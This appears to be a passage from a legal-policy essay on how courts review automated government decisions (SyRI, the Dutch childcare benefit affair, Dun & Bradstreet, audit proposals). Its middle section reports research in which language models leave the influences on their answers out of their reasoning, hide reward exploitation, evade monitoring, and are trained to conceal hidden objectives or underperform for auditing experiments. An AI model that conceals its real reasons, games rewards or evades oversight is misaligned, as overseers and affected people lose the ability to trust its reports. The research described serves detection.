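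If the claimants had had to prove that SyRI discriminated, they would probably have lost, because the evidence was in the secret model. The American privacy group EPIC reported in *Dutch Court Rules Secret Welfare Algorithm Violates Human Rights* (2020) that the judges saw a risk that SyRI would accidentally make biased connections. They did not find that it had done so. A judge in Houston had already objected to scores that teachers could not check, but his ruling protected people who stood to lose their jobs. The Hague court applied the same objection to a system that only selected people for investigation.

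The state reasonably worried that people would game the system. A claimant who knows that investigators look for low water use at a supposed home can leave a tap running. But this worry justifies keeping the exact indicators and thresholds secret much better than it justifies withholding the system's results. The legislation required the bodies that received risk reports to tell the minister what their investigations had found, so the state could have published how many flagged people had done nothing wrong, in total and by neighbourhood, without revealing any indicators.

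A ruling of this kind can stop an accurate system as well as a bad one, and the people whom SyRI flagged could not learn from it whether the system had treated them fairly. A government can respond by opening the next system to inspection, or by abandoning it and looking for a less visible one. Still, the alternative was to accept the state's description on trust, as English courts had done with Horizon.

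The case took a little under two years. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The state did not appeal. When the case ended, nobody outside the government had seen the risk model, so the public did not learn which facts raised a person's score.

### The all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefit

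Dutch working parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and may later ask for proof that the parent paid the rest. Until October 2019, a parent who could not prove that she had paid all the costs generally lost the whole benefit.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 80%. She receives €8,000 and must pay the other €2,000 herself, but can prove only €1,500 of that payment. If the benefit were proportional to the €9,500 of proven costs, she would be entitled to €7,600 and would have to repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the full €8,000. Many families could not pay such sums, and some lost their homes.

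*Driemaal is geen scheepsrecht* (van de Beeten and van de Beeten, 2021) points out that the tax authority based this rule on the Childcare Act. From 2011, the Council of State, which heard the final appeals, accepted the authority's reading of the Act. In October 2019 it changed its position and held that the authority could set a lower repayment in proportion to what the parent had failed to prove. The judges did this by reinterpreting the legislation, which required no new information about software.

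Parents and judges could both see how harsh the rule was, from the letters and the case files. The Robodebt tribunal had rejected the faulty method, but here the highest court had endorsed the rule. Disclosing more about the tax authority's computers would not have helped a parent whose judges thought the law required her to repay everything.

The tax authority also withheld evidence that supported some parents, according to a lecture published by Nationaal Archief, the Dutch national archive. This evidence included notes of telephone calls in which parents had asked what information they still needed to send. Some district courts complained to the Council of State about this, but according to the lecture, lower judges also knew that a ruling in a parent's favour would not survive an appeal. The strict rule therefore made the missing evidence less useful, because even a judge who believed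 that a parent had tried to cooperate might have felt bound to make her repay.

A legal specialist in the authority's benefits department saw at least part of the problem early. In March 2017, after a ruling by the Council of State, she wrote a memo about 300 people whose benefit the department had stopped. She said the department had used the wrong legal ground, given no reasons and left objections unanswered for two years. She advised it to accept the complaints and offer compensation, but it did not do so at the time. A parliamentary inquiry heard about the memo in November 2020. As with the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt, the people affected had no way of knowing about the memo.

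### Who found the use of nationality

The tax authority also used a *risk classification model*, software that scored childcare benefit applications so that officials could check the riskiest ones. This fault was separate from the repayment rule, but the two could combine. The model helped determine whose papers an official examined, and the rule then set how much a parent lost if anything was missing.

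Suppose two mothers each lack proof of €500. The model gives the first mother a high score, partly because she is not Dutch, and an official asks for her receipts. Nobody examines the second mother's file. The first mother then receives a demand for €8,000. The reason stated in it, the missing proof, is true, as was the reason in the refusal letter in the earlier visa example. When she appeals, the court does not need to ask why the official picked her file. Her nationality is a hidden reason for the check, and she could win or lose without learning about it.

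The Dutch Data Protection Authority began an investigation in 2019, after press reports about the tax authority's interest in parents' second nationality. In July 2020 it reported that the tax authority had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator in the risk model, and called this use unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of people's dual nationality that it should have deleted, and had used nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator later imposed a €2.75 million fine.

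EU data protection law lets such a regulator demand all the information it needs for an investigation, and the regulator does not have to decide anyone's benefit claim. It could therefore ask directly which data the model used. An individual parent had no comparable power, and a judge hearing her appeal had no reason to look into the model's data. After the finding, parents knew that nationality had counted, but because it was one indicator among several, they could not tell whether the model would have selected them without it.

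### The Council of State's review of itself

In December 2020 the parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits affair criticised the courts as well as the government, and asked every branch of the state to examine its own part. The government resigned the next month. Van Ettekoven (2021), president of the Council of State's administrative law division, replied in a law journal that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on a point of law.

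His division nevertheless began a review of its own role, supervised by an outside committee led by Henk Kummeling, rector of Utrecht University. In *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), the Council of State told parliament that it had consulted people inside and outside the court. It published the result, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), on 19 November 2021.

The review concluded that the division had kept to the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until October 2019 and abandoned it too late, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. Courts rarely publish such criticism of their own case law. It is also an admission that more appeals would not have solved the problem, since each parent who lost added another precedent for the next judge to follow. The district courts published their own review in October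 2021, the same month that the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, issued an opinion on the legal protection of Dutch citizens.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian woman, whom the courts call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated credit assessment by another company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her a poor risk. Her dispute with a private business led to the EU's leading ruling on what someone can demand after an automated decision. The ruling is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies to most public authorities.

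CK relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The company had told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

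CK then asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the company comply. The city refused, saying the company had told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. She went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company needed to disclose.

The Vienna judges had reason to doubt the explanation. The EU's highest court recorded in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the information CK had received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. Yet the phone company had concluded from the assessment it was sent that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The explanation either described a different calculation or left out something important.

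Comparing an explanation with the result is easy and requires no access to the model, but it exposes a false explanation only when the two disagree. If a company had told CK that her credit was poor because of her address, its explanation would have passed this test even if the calculation had depended mainly on her age. A later section describes experiments that test whether an explanation is faithful.

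To make a stronger check, the court's expert wanted information that included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the scores that the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after CK's. If two people with the same relevant data had received different scores, the company's account of its rule could not be complete.

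### What the company had to explain

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company had to describe, concisely and understandably, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to CK's data, so that she could tell which of her data it had used. The explanation was meant to let her give her side and contest the decision, so general information about credit scoring was not enough. If the real assessment differed from the one it had shown her, the company had to explain the difference.

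Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. A customer who is told, accurately and completely, that her score is a weighted sum of 40 variables may still not know what went wrong. The Court added that a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. That seems to rule out the defence that nobody understands the model, but it leaves open how a company should explain a model that its own engineers cannot interpret.

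The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the company might say that she would have received the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then correct the length of residence if it was wrong. But the statement could be true and still leave out a factor such as her sex, which was on the expert's list of data. The company's duty to say which data it used should reveal that factor, if the company answers honestly.

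The Vienna judges had asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The Court did not give her everything on the expert's list. It said she could check her personal data under another part of Article 15, and that she was entitled to see the credit profile. She will often need someone with access to the company's method to check whether its account of that method is true.

The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the comparison scores. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this.

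This lets a judge examine the model behind an explanation without making the model public, whereas in Houston and The Hague the systems stayed secret and the judges ruled against them. But a judge who examines a model without hearing from an opposing expert may miss problems that the expert would notice. The Vienna court had already needed an expert even to tell it what to ask for.

Public bodies must follow the same article, but the right covers only decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. An EU resident whose benefit claim failed because an official relied heavily on a risk score could use that argument. The argument would be harder to make for someone whom a system like SyRI merely selected for investigation. Governments can also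 restrict the right by legislation if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

After the ruling, CK's case went back to Vienna, because the Court of Justice only interprets EU law and leaves the decision to the national court. By then, more than five years had passed since an Austrian court first held that she was entitled to an explanation.

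## Experiments on finding a model's hidden reasons

Nobody can tell from court cases how many hidden reasons go undetected, but researchers can plant a hidden reason in an AI model and count how often someone finds it. Most of these experiments use *language models*, the software behind chatbots. The models often left the real influence on an answer out of their written reasoning. In the largest set of audits, an automated investigator that could only chat with a model identified its planted behaviour in about a third of attempts.

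A judge who wanted to know why a language model reached a decision could ask the model, read the reasoning it wrote before answering, or have an expert examine the numbers inside it. The written reasoning, which researchers call the *chain of thought*, can leave out what produced the answer, even though the model writes it first. It nonetheless looks the most promising of the three because it resembles an official's notes from the time of the decision, which English courts trust more than an explanation drafted after a claim arrives.

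### How a faithfulness test works

To test whether a model's explanation is faithful, researchers need to know what produced the output. They can't easily determine this by inspecting a language model, so they introduce a possible influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches from C to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor.

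Suppose they do this with 100 questions and the model switches to the cue's answer on 30 of them. If its reasoning mentions the cue in 12 of those 30 cases, its faithfulness rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count because there was no influence to report. A court reviewing an official's decision normally has only the equivalent of the second run, the decision made with the extra factor present.

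Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of cue on two models trained to write out long reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a judge could not have assumed that longer reasoning was more candid.

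Anthropic's researchers also trained the models further by rewarding them for good results. This made the reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit a cue to earn rewards, the cue appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### Rates for newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The cues changed an answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was not reliably higher for larger models.

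How often the reasoning acknowledged a cue also depended on the kind of cue. It acknowledged 79.4% of cues saying that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, 53.9% of those giving the professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those claiming that the model had given the same answer before. The last kind resembles what happened in *Naidu*, where officials rejected a second visa application because they had rejected the first. A model can easily leave this kind of influence out of its reasoning, because it can usually find another argument for the same answer.

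These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a cue. Young's main measure used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the cue. A second measure first searched for keywords and accepted any match, which raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. Reasoning could pass the second measure but fail the first if it mentioned the professor, stated an intention to solve the problem independently and then argued for the professor's answer. A refusal letter could similarly mention a risk score without giving it as a reason.

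Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that models became much more likely to acknowledge the cues that influenced them between 2025 and 2026. His cues were more explicit, his judge may have been more generous, and the developer may have updated the model. He also ran each question only once without a cue, so some switches may have been accidental. A model whose answers varied between runs could have switched to the cue's answer without being influenced by the cue, and would then have had no influence to acknowledge.

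### Reasoning that the affected person never sees

Many services show users the answer and hide the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a cue, and searched the reasoning and the answer text separately for words connected with the cue.

| Where the cue appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
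| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A reader who saw only the answers would have missed the cue in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about one in eight for a reader who also saw the reasoning. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", could easily appear for unrelated reasons.

The models may have had little reason to mention the cue in their answers, because the prompt asked them to select exactly one option. An authority that asked a model to draft a statement of reasons might get a fuller account. Even so, disclosing the reasoning would often give a claimant information missing from the decision letter, but an authority can do this only if someone has kept the reasoning.

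Models also give bad reasons when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes answers that relied on plainly illogical steps without acknowledging them in the reasoning. The researchers then gave each model its own reasoning in a fresh session and asked it to look for such steps, which is roughly what cross-examining a model would involve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its answers in which people had confirmed this fault, but also 40 others that the researchers had not counted as faulty. About three-quarters of its flags would therefore have been false leads for a lawyer relying on them.

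A model in a fresh session has no memory of the earlier one. It processes the old reasoning much as an outsider would, so it may detect a bad argument but can't report an influence that the text leaves out.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date, in September 2026 and reported that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. In the tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model read what Astra had written and tried to work out what Astra had done. In some tests, the testers had changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and the second model had to say whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. The second model did worse with Astra's reasoning than with that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

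The main cause was that Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the difference disappeared, but it persisted in two sets of tests, one of which concerned patients' opinions in health questions. The testers' change shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale". Similarly, the visa official who refused a red-rated applicant over an unexplained deposit gave a reason that seemed independent of the rating.

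In the same health test, final answers from Astra, the newer model, cited the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, but Astra's reasoning revealed less. Disclosing a model's answers is therefore a poor substitute for disclosing its reasoning, and vice versa.

Astra may write less reasoning because it needs less. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was under four minutes. Reasoning done this way would leave a court no notes to read, just as if an official had done half an hour's work in his head.

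OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over what its reasoning revealed. Its *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that the findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But the shorter reasoning also appeared in ordinary tests. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's chain of thought. This finding is more credible than a favourable one would be, because OpenAI was reporting a weakness in its own product.

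Astra uses *looped Transformers*, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts worried more about future models, because they feared other companies would copy and extend the design until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI said it was quite confident that the design did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

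### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

In a faithfulness test, the researchers know which cue to look for, whereas a claimant usually doesn't know what the hidden reason is, or whether there is one. An auditing experiment is closer to the claimant's position, because one group of researchers trains a model to behave in some concealed way and another group has to find out what that behavior is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to seek high scores from its training process in ways its makers had not intended, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of them found it. In a separate experiment by Taylor et al., testing models from outside was not enough for auditors to identify those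 that were deliberately underperforming.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They built 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russian interests in policy discussions or agreeing with users who were wrong. They also trained the targets not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The investigator examined each target 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers varied its other tools.

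| What the investigator could do besides chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the target continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Read the results of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Adjust the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

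The three most successful techniques worked only when another model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator to use. Without that help, the investigator did no better with these techniques than by chatting with the target, partly because it often didn't use them. For example, in two-thirds of the audits where it was able to make the target continue raw text, it never did. The lawyers in Idaho had also needed experts to understand what the state disclosed.

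All three techniques also require the investigator to send text to the model in formats that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. The supplier has to permit this, but it needn't hand over the model itself. An order for such access might meet less resistance than an order to disclose a trade secret.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the targets that were easiest to audit. On targets trained more strongly against disclosure, the same tools left the investigator slightly worse off than chat alone. The attempt to make targets more honest did the most harm, because the targets often confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these up. These results are weak evidence against disclosing a whole model to a human expert, who might use it far better, but they suggest that full disclosure does not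 guarantee that hidden reasons will be found.

One target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the target rarely exposed this, and the tools for examining its internals did not help. When the investigator had the target write users' messages, some of the users it wrote said they worked for Anthropic. The investigator could then compare how the target treated different people, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. A program that disadvantages one group of benefit claimants might similarly look sound until someone thought to test how it treats that group.

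The scoring was generous, because the investigator made ten guesses at the end of each audit and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. A claimant who put ten theories to a judge without being able to say which was correct would probably not get permission to proceed. She also couldn't assume, as the investigator could, that there was something to find. However, the investigator was a fairly small model with a fixed budget, and a skilled team with several weeks might do much better.

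### Two ways to explain a score

Many government systems produce a score without written reasoning, so any explanation has to come from elsewhere. *Feature attribution* divides the score among the facts that went into it. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in those facts that would have led to a different result.

Suppose a benefit program starts everyone at 30 points, adds 25 for irregular income and 15 for living in a listed postcode, and flags anyone who reaches 60. A woman with both features scores 70 and is flagged. Feature attribution assigns 25 points to her income and 15 to her postcode. There are also two simple counterfactual explanations, both true. She would not have been flagged if she had a regular income, which would have lowered her score to 45, or if she lived in an unlisted postcode, which would have lowered it to 55.

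Suppose instead that the program adds 40 points only when both features are present. She still scores 70, but it is no longer clear how to divide the 40 points between the features. If the postcode is added first, it contributes nothing, and the irregular income then contributes all 40. In the reverse order, the postcode contributes all 40. SHAP, a widely used method, averages over the possible orders and assigns 20 points to each feature. All three divisions add up to 40, and nothing in the program determines which one is right.

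The measured effect of her postcode also depends on whom she is compared with. Under the first program, her postcode adds 15 points compared with someone outside the listed areas, but nothing compared with her neighbours, who all have the same 15 points. A department could choose to compare her with her neighbours and truthfully report that her postcode did not explain why her score was higher than theirs.

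### When the explainer has a stake in the outcome

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom of choice makes such explanations unsuitable for legal disputes. An engineer repairing her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the customer can't use against it. Methods that work well for the engineer may therefore serve the customer badly.

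On a public set of German credit records with 20 facts about each person, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual, so the bank could tell a rejected customer about her savings and leave out her age without saying anything false. Four standard attribution methods also gave markedly different accounts of the same prediction. On a set of diabetes records, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the explanations differed even for those predictions, so the bank could influence its explanations by choosing which model to use.

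None of this requires the bank to lie, although a party can also deliberately give a misleading explanation. An opposing expert who saw the code might catch a crude manipulation, but she would find it much harder to show that the bank should have used another reasonable method, because a complicated model generally has no single correct explanation. If a company could satisfy the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling by telling a customer how one change in her data would have altered the result, it could choose which change to mention.

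Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test its decisions directly. She would have to run the model anyway to check whether the explanations matched the decisions, and with the same effort she could compare its results for men and women on records she chose herself.

This seems right for an examiner with that access, but an authority's explanation is still somewhat useful to a court. Judges review the stated reason, and a test that contradicts it may give a claimant grounds for her case. An individual without access may also have only the explanation to rely on when she decides whether to sue.

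The claim that a complicated model has no single true reason also matters less for some legal questions than for others. In the second benefit program, nobody can say what share of the 40 points belongs to the postcode, but anyone who can rerun the program can show that the woman would not have been flagged without the postcode. That may be enough if the law forbids the authority to consider postcodes at all, but it is not enough when a judge must decide which of several factors was dominant, as in some improper purpose cases. The answer may then depend on how the expert chose to divide the points.

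### Which results apply to government systems

Many of the systems that courts have examined, such as Robodebt, the South African bank check and Idaho's budget spreadsheet, were far simpler than a language model. These programs produce no chain of thought, so the faithfulness rates don't apply to them. Anyone who has the rule and the person's data can work out how each fact affected the result. Bordt and colleagues expected that much of their criticism would not apply to models that people can understand directly, although they knew of no research on such models in disputes between opposing parties. A formula that people can read may still use bad data, as Idaho's did.

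The criticism applies much more directly to systems like the Home Office's tool for suspected sham marriages. That tool was a random forest, one of the kinds of model that Bordt and colleagues tested. If the Home Office explained a couple's rating by their age difference, the couple could not tell whether another explanation method would have identified a different factor.

The tests on language models are most relevant where officials use a chatbot to make or draft decisions. But the percentages will not transfer, because Young's models answered quiz questions with one correct answer, and most of his cues were stated outright in a sentence. A postcode in a long benefit file is less conspicuous, and a discretionary decision gives the model a wider choice of acceptable reasons to cite instead. A model might therefore mention the postcode less often than Young's models mentioned the professor,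 but only testing on such files would show how much less.

The hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* were also artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one into a model on purpose, and they acknowledge that this may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself. The Dutch regulator did not need these techniques to discover that the childcare benefit model used nationality, because it could question the tax authority directly.

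The method used in these experiments should apply to government systems better than the numerical results do. A department could run a thousand files through its model twice, changing only the postcode, then count how many decisions changed and how many of the drafted reasons mentioned the postcode. An outsider would need access to the model to do the same, and the teachers' expert in Houston could not reproduce an existing score. A legal right to test a system would address that problem.

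A department could also run this test on its officials, since many automated decisions pass through a person. It could give two groups of caseworkers the same visa files, rated red for one group and green for the other. If the first group refused more applicants, the rating had influenced them, whatever they believed about their own judgment. The department could then count how often their refusal letters mentioned the rating.

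## Proposals for changing how courts review automated decisions

A department can test whether a postcode or a risk rating influences its decisions, but English law does not generally require it to. Legal scholars and computer scientists have suggested ways to make authorities keep better records, find out more about their own software and let others test it. Some would also make an authority prove its case if it cannot explain its system. Most of these proposals would extend rules that English judges already apply.

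### Reviewing how an authority built and used its system

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose that courts and regulators examine the whole process of commissioning, building and using a system instead of asking for an explanation of the model. The authority would keep records at four stages of that process. They call this *reviewability* and take the idea from English judicial review, which usually checks how an official made a decision. Cobbe had already worked out how that law could apply to government software.

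| Stage | Examples of what the authority would record | A fault the records could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, impact assessments, the supplier's contract | Nobody checked for discrimination |
| Model building | Where the data came from, what staff removed, how they tested the model | The data left out a region |
| Decision-making | The data entered, the output, what the official did with it | The software used another person's savings |
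| Investigation | Audits, complaints and later changes | Officials knew of a fault and left it |

Cobbe and colleagues argue that explanations of a model often miss what went wrong, because many problems begin with its purpose or its designers' assumptions. To find out whether an authority had relied on irrelevant factors, a judge could examine records of which factors the designers chose, what data they used to train the model, and what officials entered about the claimant, without needing to understand the model's internal workings. In Idaho, such records would have shown that the state had discarded most of its data, a fact the participants' lawyers had to discover by questioning officials under oath.

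The method works less well for a factor that nobody chose. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams cites a marketing company's finding that HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who supported Brexit. She imagines a decision in which a person's vote was legally relevant, and asks whether software could use sauce purchases to predict it. An official would dismiss the purchases as irrelevant, but the prediction might be accurate. Records would show that the system received shopping data, but not necessarily how much weight it gave to sauce purchases. Williams thinks the law on relevant factors will have to become more sophisticated to deal with such cases.

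She also expects judges to review how authorities measure a system's performance. In her example, a system has to find the suns among 23 pictures, of which 14 show suns and nine show lightning bolts. It selects seven pictures, and four of them show suns. It has found 29% of the suns, 57% of its selections are correct, and it has classified 43% of all the pictures correctly. If the suns were people committing fraud, the 29% would matter most to an authority that wanted to catch them, and the 57% would matter most to the three innocent people it investigated.

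Choosing between these measures is a policy decision, even if a supplier's engineers made it. A designer may have to set a threshold for how many false accusations are acceptable, which an official working without software might never have stated. Williams points out that this gives judges more to review than a human decision does. She accepts that judges may then defer less to the authority.

Keeping all these records costs money. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything could threaten people's privacy, and that an authority could bury the important documents among irrelevant ones, deliberately or by accident. They would limit the records to information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people likely to need it. But the authority must decide what is relevant before anyone has complained. Its staff will also know that a judge may read what they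 write, so a record of the system's purpose could be as carefully worded as the consultation paper in *Evans*.

### A duty to inquire before relying on a tool

In the 1970s a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. It had little time to select pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Education Secretary thought the council's decision was unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. He lost in the House of Lords. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

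*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that this *Tameside* duty also applies to officials who rely on software. If a program's recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the facts of the case and whether the program is suitable and reliable. How far the inquiry must go would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the program. The duty would cover decisions that officials make with a program's help, most of which fall outside Article 22C.

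The hypothetical benefit claimant, whom an official disbelieved because of her risk score, could use this argument. The department would have to show what it knew about the score's reliability when it gave the score to its officials. If it had never checked, she could win without proving that the score was wrong, much as Bridges won his challenge to facial recognition. This duty to inquire is wider than the equality duty in his case because it covers any kind of unreliability. A caseworker can't test a model before writing each letter, so a department could make one thorough inquiry for all its staff.

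The claimant would still have to find out that the department had used a score. If she won, the department could make the inquiries it had failed to make and refuse her claim again. Those inquiries might show that the scores were often wrong, but not whether her score had changed the official's mind.

### How strictly courts should enforce the duty

At present, judges give authorities considerable freedom to decide what to investigate. In a 2014 dispute about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that an authority is not legally required to make further inquiries merely because they would be sensible or even desirable. Under the *Wednesbury* standard, named after an earlier case, a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational.

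Huq reports that Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, doubts that this is enough. Craig would make the duty more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can require more. If an authority relies substantially on a program, information about the program's reliability may become central to the decision, and deciding without it may be irrational. He also cites a 2019 ruling that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

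The difference would matter most when an authority had asked some questions but not enough. Suppose a supplier tells two councils that its tool for assessing care needs is 90% accurate. The first council buys it without asking how the supplier tested it. The second reads the test report, learns that the test covered only people under 65, and uses the tool for pensioners anyway because the supplier expects similar results.

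The first council could lose under either standard. The second might win under the present standard, because a judge may think another test would have been wise without thinking every reasonable council would have insisted on it. Under closer review, the judge could decide for herself whether the inquiry was adequate. Huq's solution is therefore easier to apply to complete neglect than to a weak inquiry. Craig's solution would catch more weak inquiries, but judges would have to decide how much testing is enough.

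A recent police mistake shows how a false output could also survive review under the present standard. West Midlands Police supported a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a football match in Birmingham in November 2025. Their intelligence cited an earlier match between West Ham United and Maccabi that never took place. According to Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*, an official report found that Microsoft's Copilot had invented it. A list of fixtures would have revealed the mistake. But because the match was one detail in a larger dossier, a judge might have held that the police could rationally have reached the same conclusion without checking it.

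### Audits as part of the duty of candour

*The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) proposes reinforcing the duty of candour with algorithmic audits. An audit examines a system's code, data and results, and how people use it. The judge would receive the audit, along with evidence from an expert who could explain it. The UK government has recommended periodic reviews of such systems.

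The main difficulty is whether the duty would require an authority to disclose an existing audit or to commission a new one. An authority already has to reveal relevant documents that hurt its case, so requiring it to disclose an existing audit would change little. A duty to commission one would go much further, since candour has traditionally concerned what the authority knows or can find in its files. But only a duty to commission an audit would have helped Bridges, because South Wales Police had never obtained the information he needed about the software.

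An audit could expose a bias that no individual file reveals, or show that officials use a tool differently from how its designers expected. Its value depends partly on who carries it out. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, reviewers who found errors lowered the Board's accuracy figure. An auditor chosen and paid by a department might similarly have reason not to search thoroughly. A judge could reduce this risk by letting the claimant's expert propose some of the tests.

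Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards acknowledge that an authority may resist disclosure to protect national security or a criminal investigation, or to stop people gaming the system. They accept that judicial review deals mostly with individual claims and cannot correct every fault in a system, so they would also require any government system to pass an assessment covering equality, human rights and data protection before it goes into use. This would protect people who never sue, provided officials did not treat the assessment as a formality.

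### Why an audit needs many cases

Suppose a system flags 30% of one group of claimants for investigation and 20% of another. An auditor checks 50 claimants from each group and finds that the system flagged 15 in the first and 10 in the second. She wants to know whether chance could easily have produced this gap.

She first works out how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the system flagged both groups at the same rate. It flagged 25% of the 100 people across both groups. With 50 people in each group, the typical chance variation is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/50)), or about 8.7 percentage points. The actual gap of 10 points is about 1.2 times that. Statisticians call this ratio *z* and usually want it to be about 2 or more before they rule out chance. If the system flagged both groups at the same rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear in about one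 sample in four.

With 500 people in each group, the same percentages mean 150 people flagged in one group and 100 in the other. The typical chance variation falls to about 2.7 points, and *z* rises to about 3.7. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in 4,000 samples. For these percentages, the auditor needs 150 people in each group to reach a *z* of 2.

A single claimant has one case, and even a law centre with 100 clients might not have enough cases to tell whether a system is fair. Access to the authority's aggregate data matters because it covers every case. A sample that is too small to reveal unfairness is not evidence that the system is fair. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists a claim against the American department store Macy's that failed because the sample was too small, although the claimant had obtained evidence about the system.

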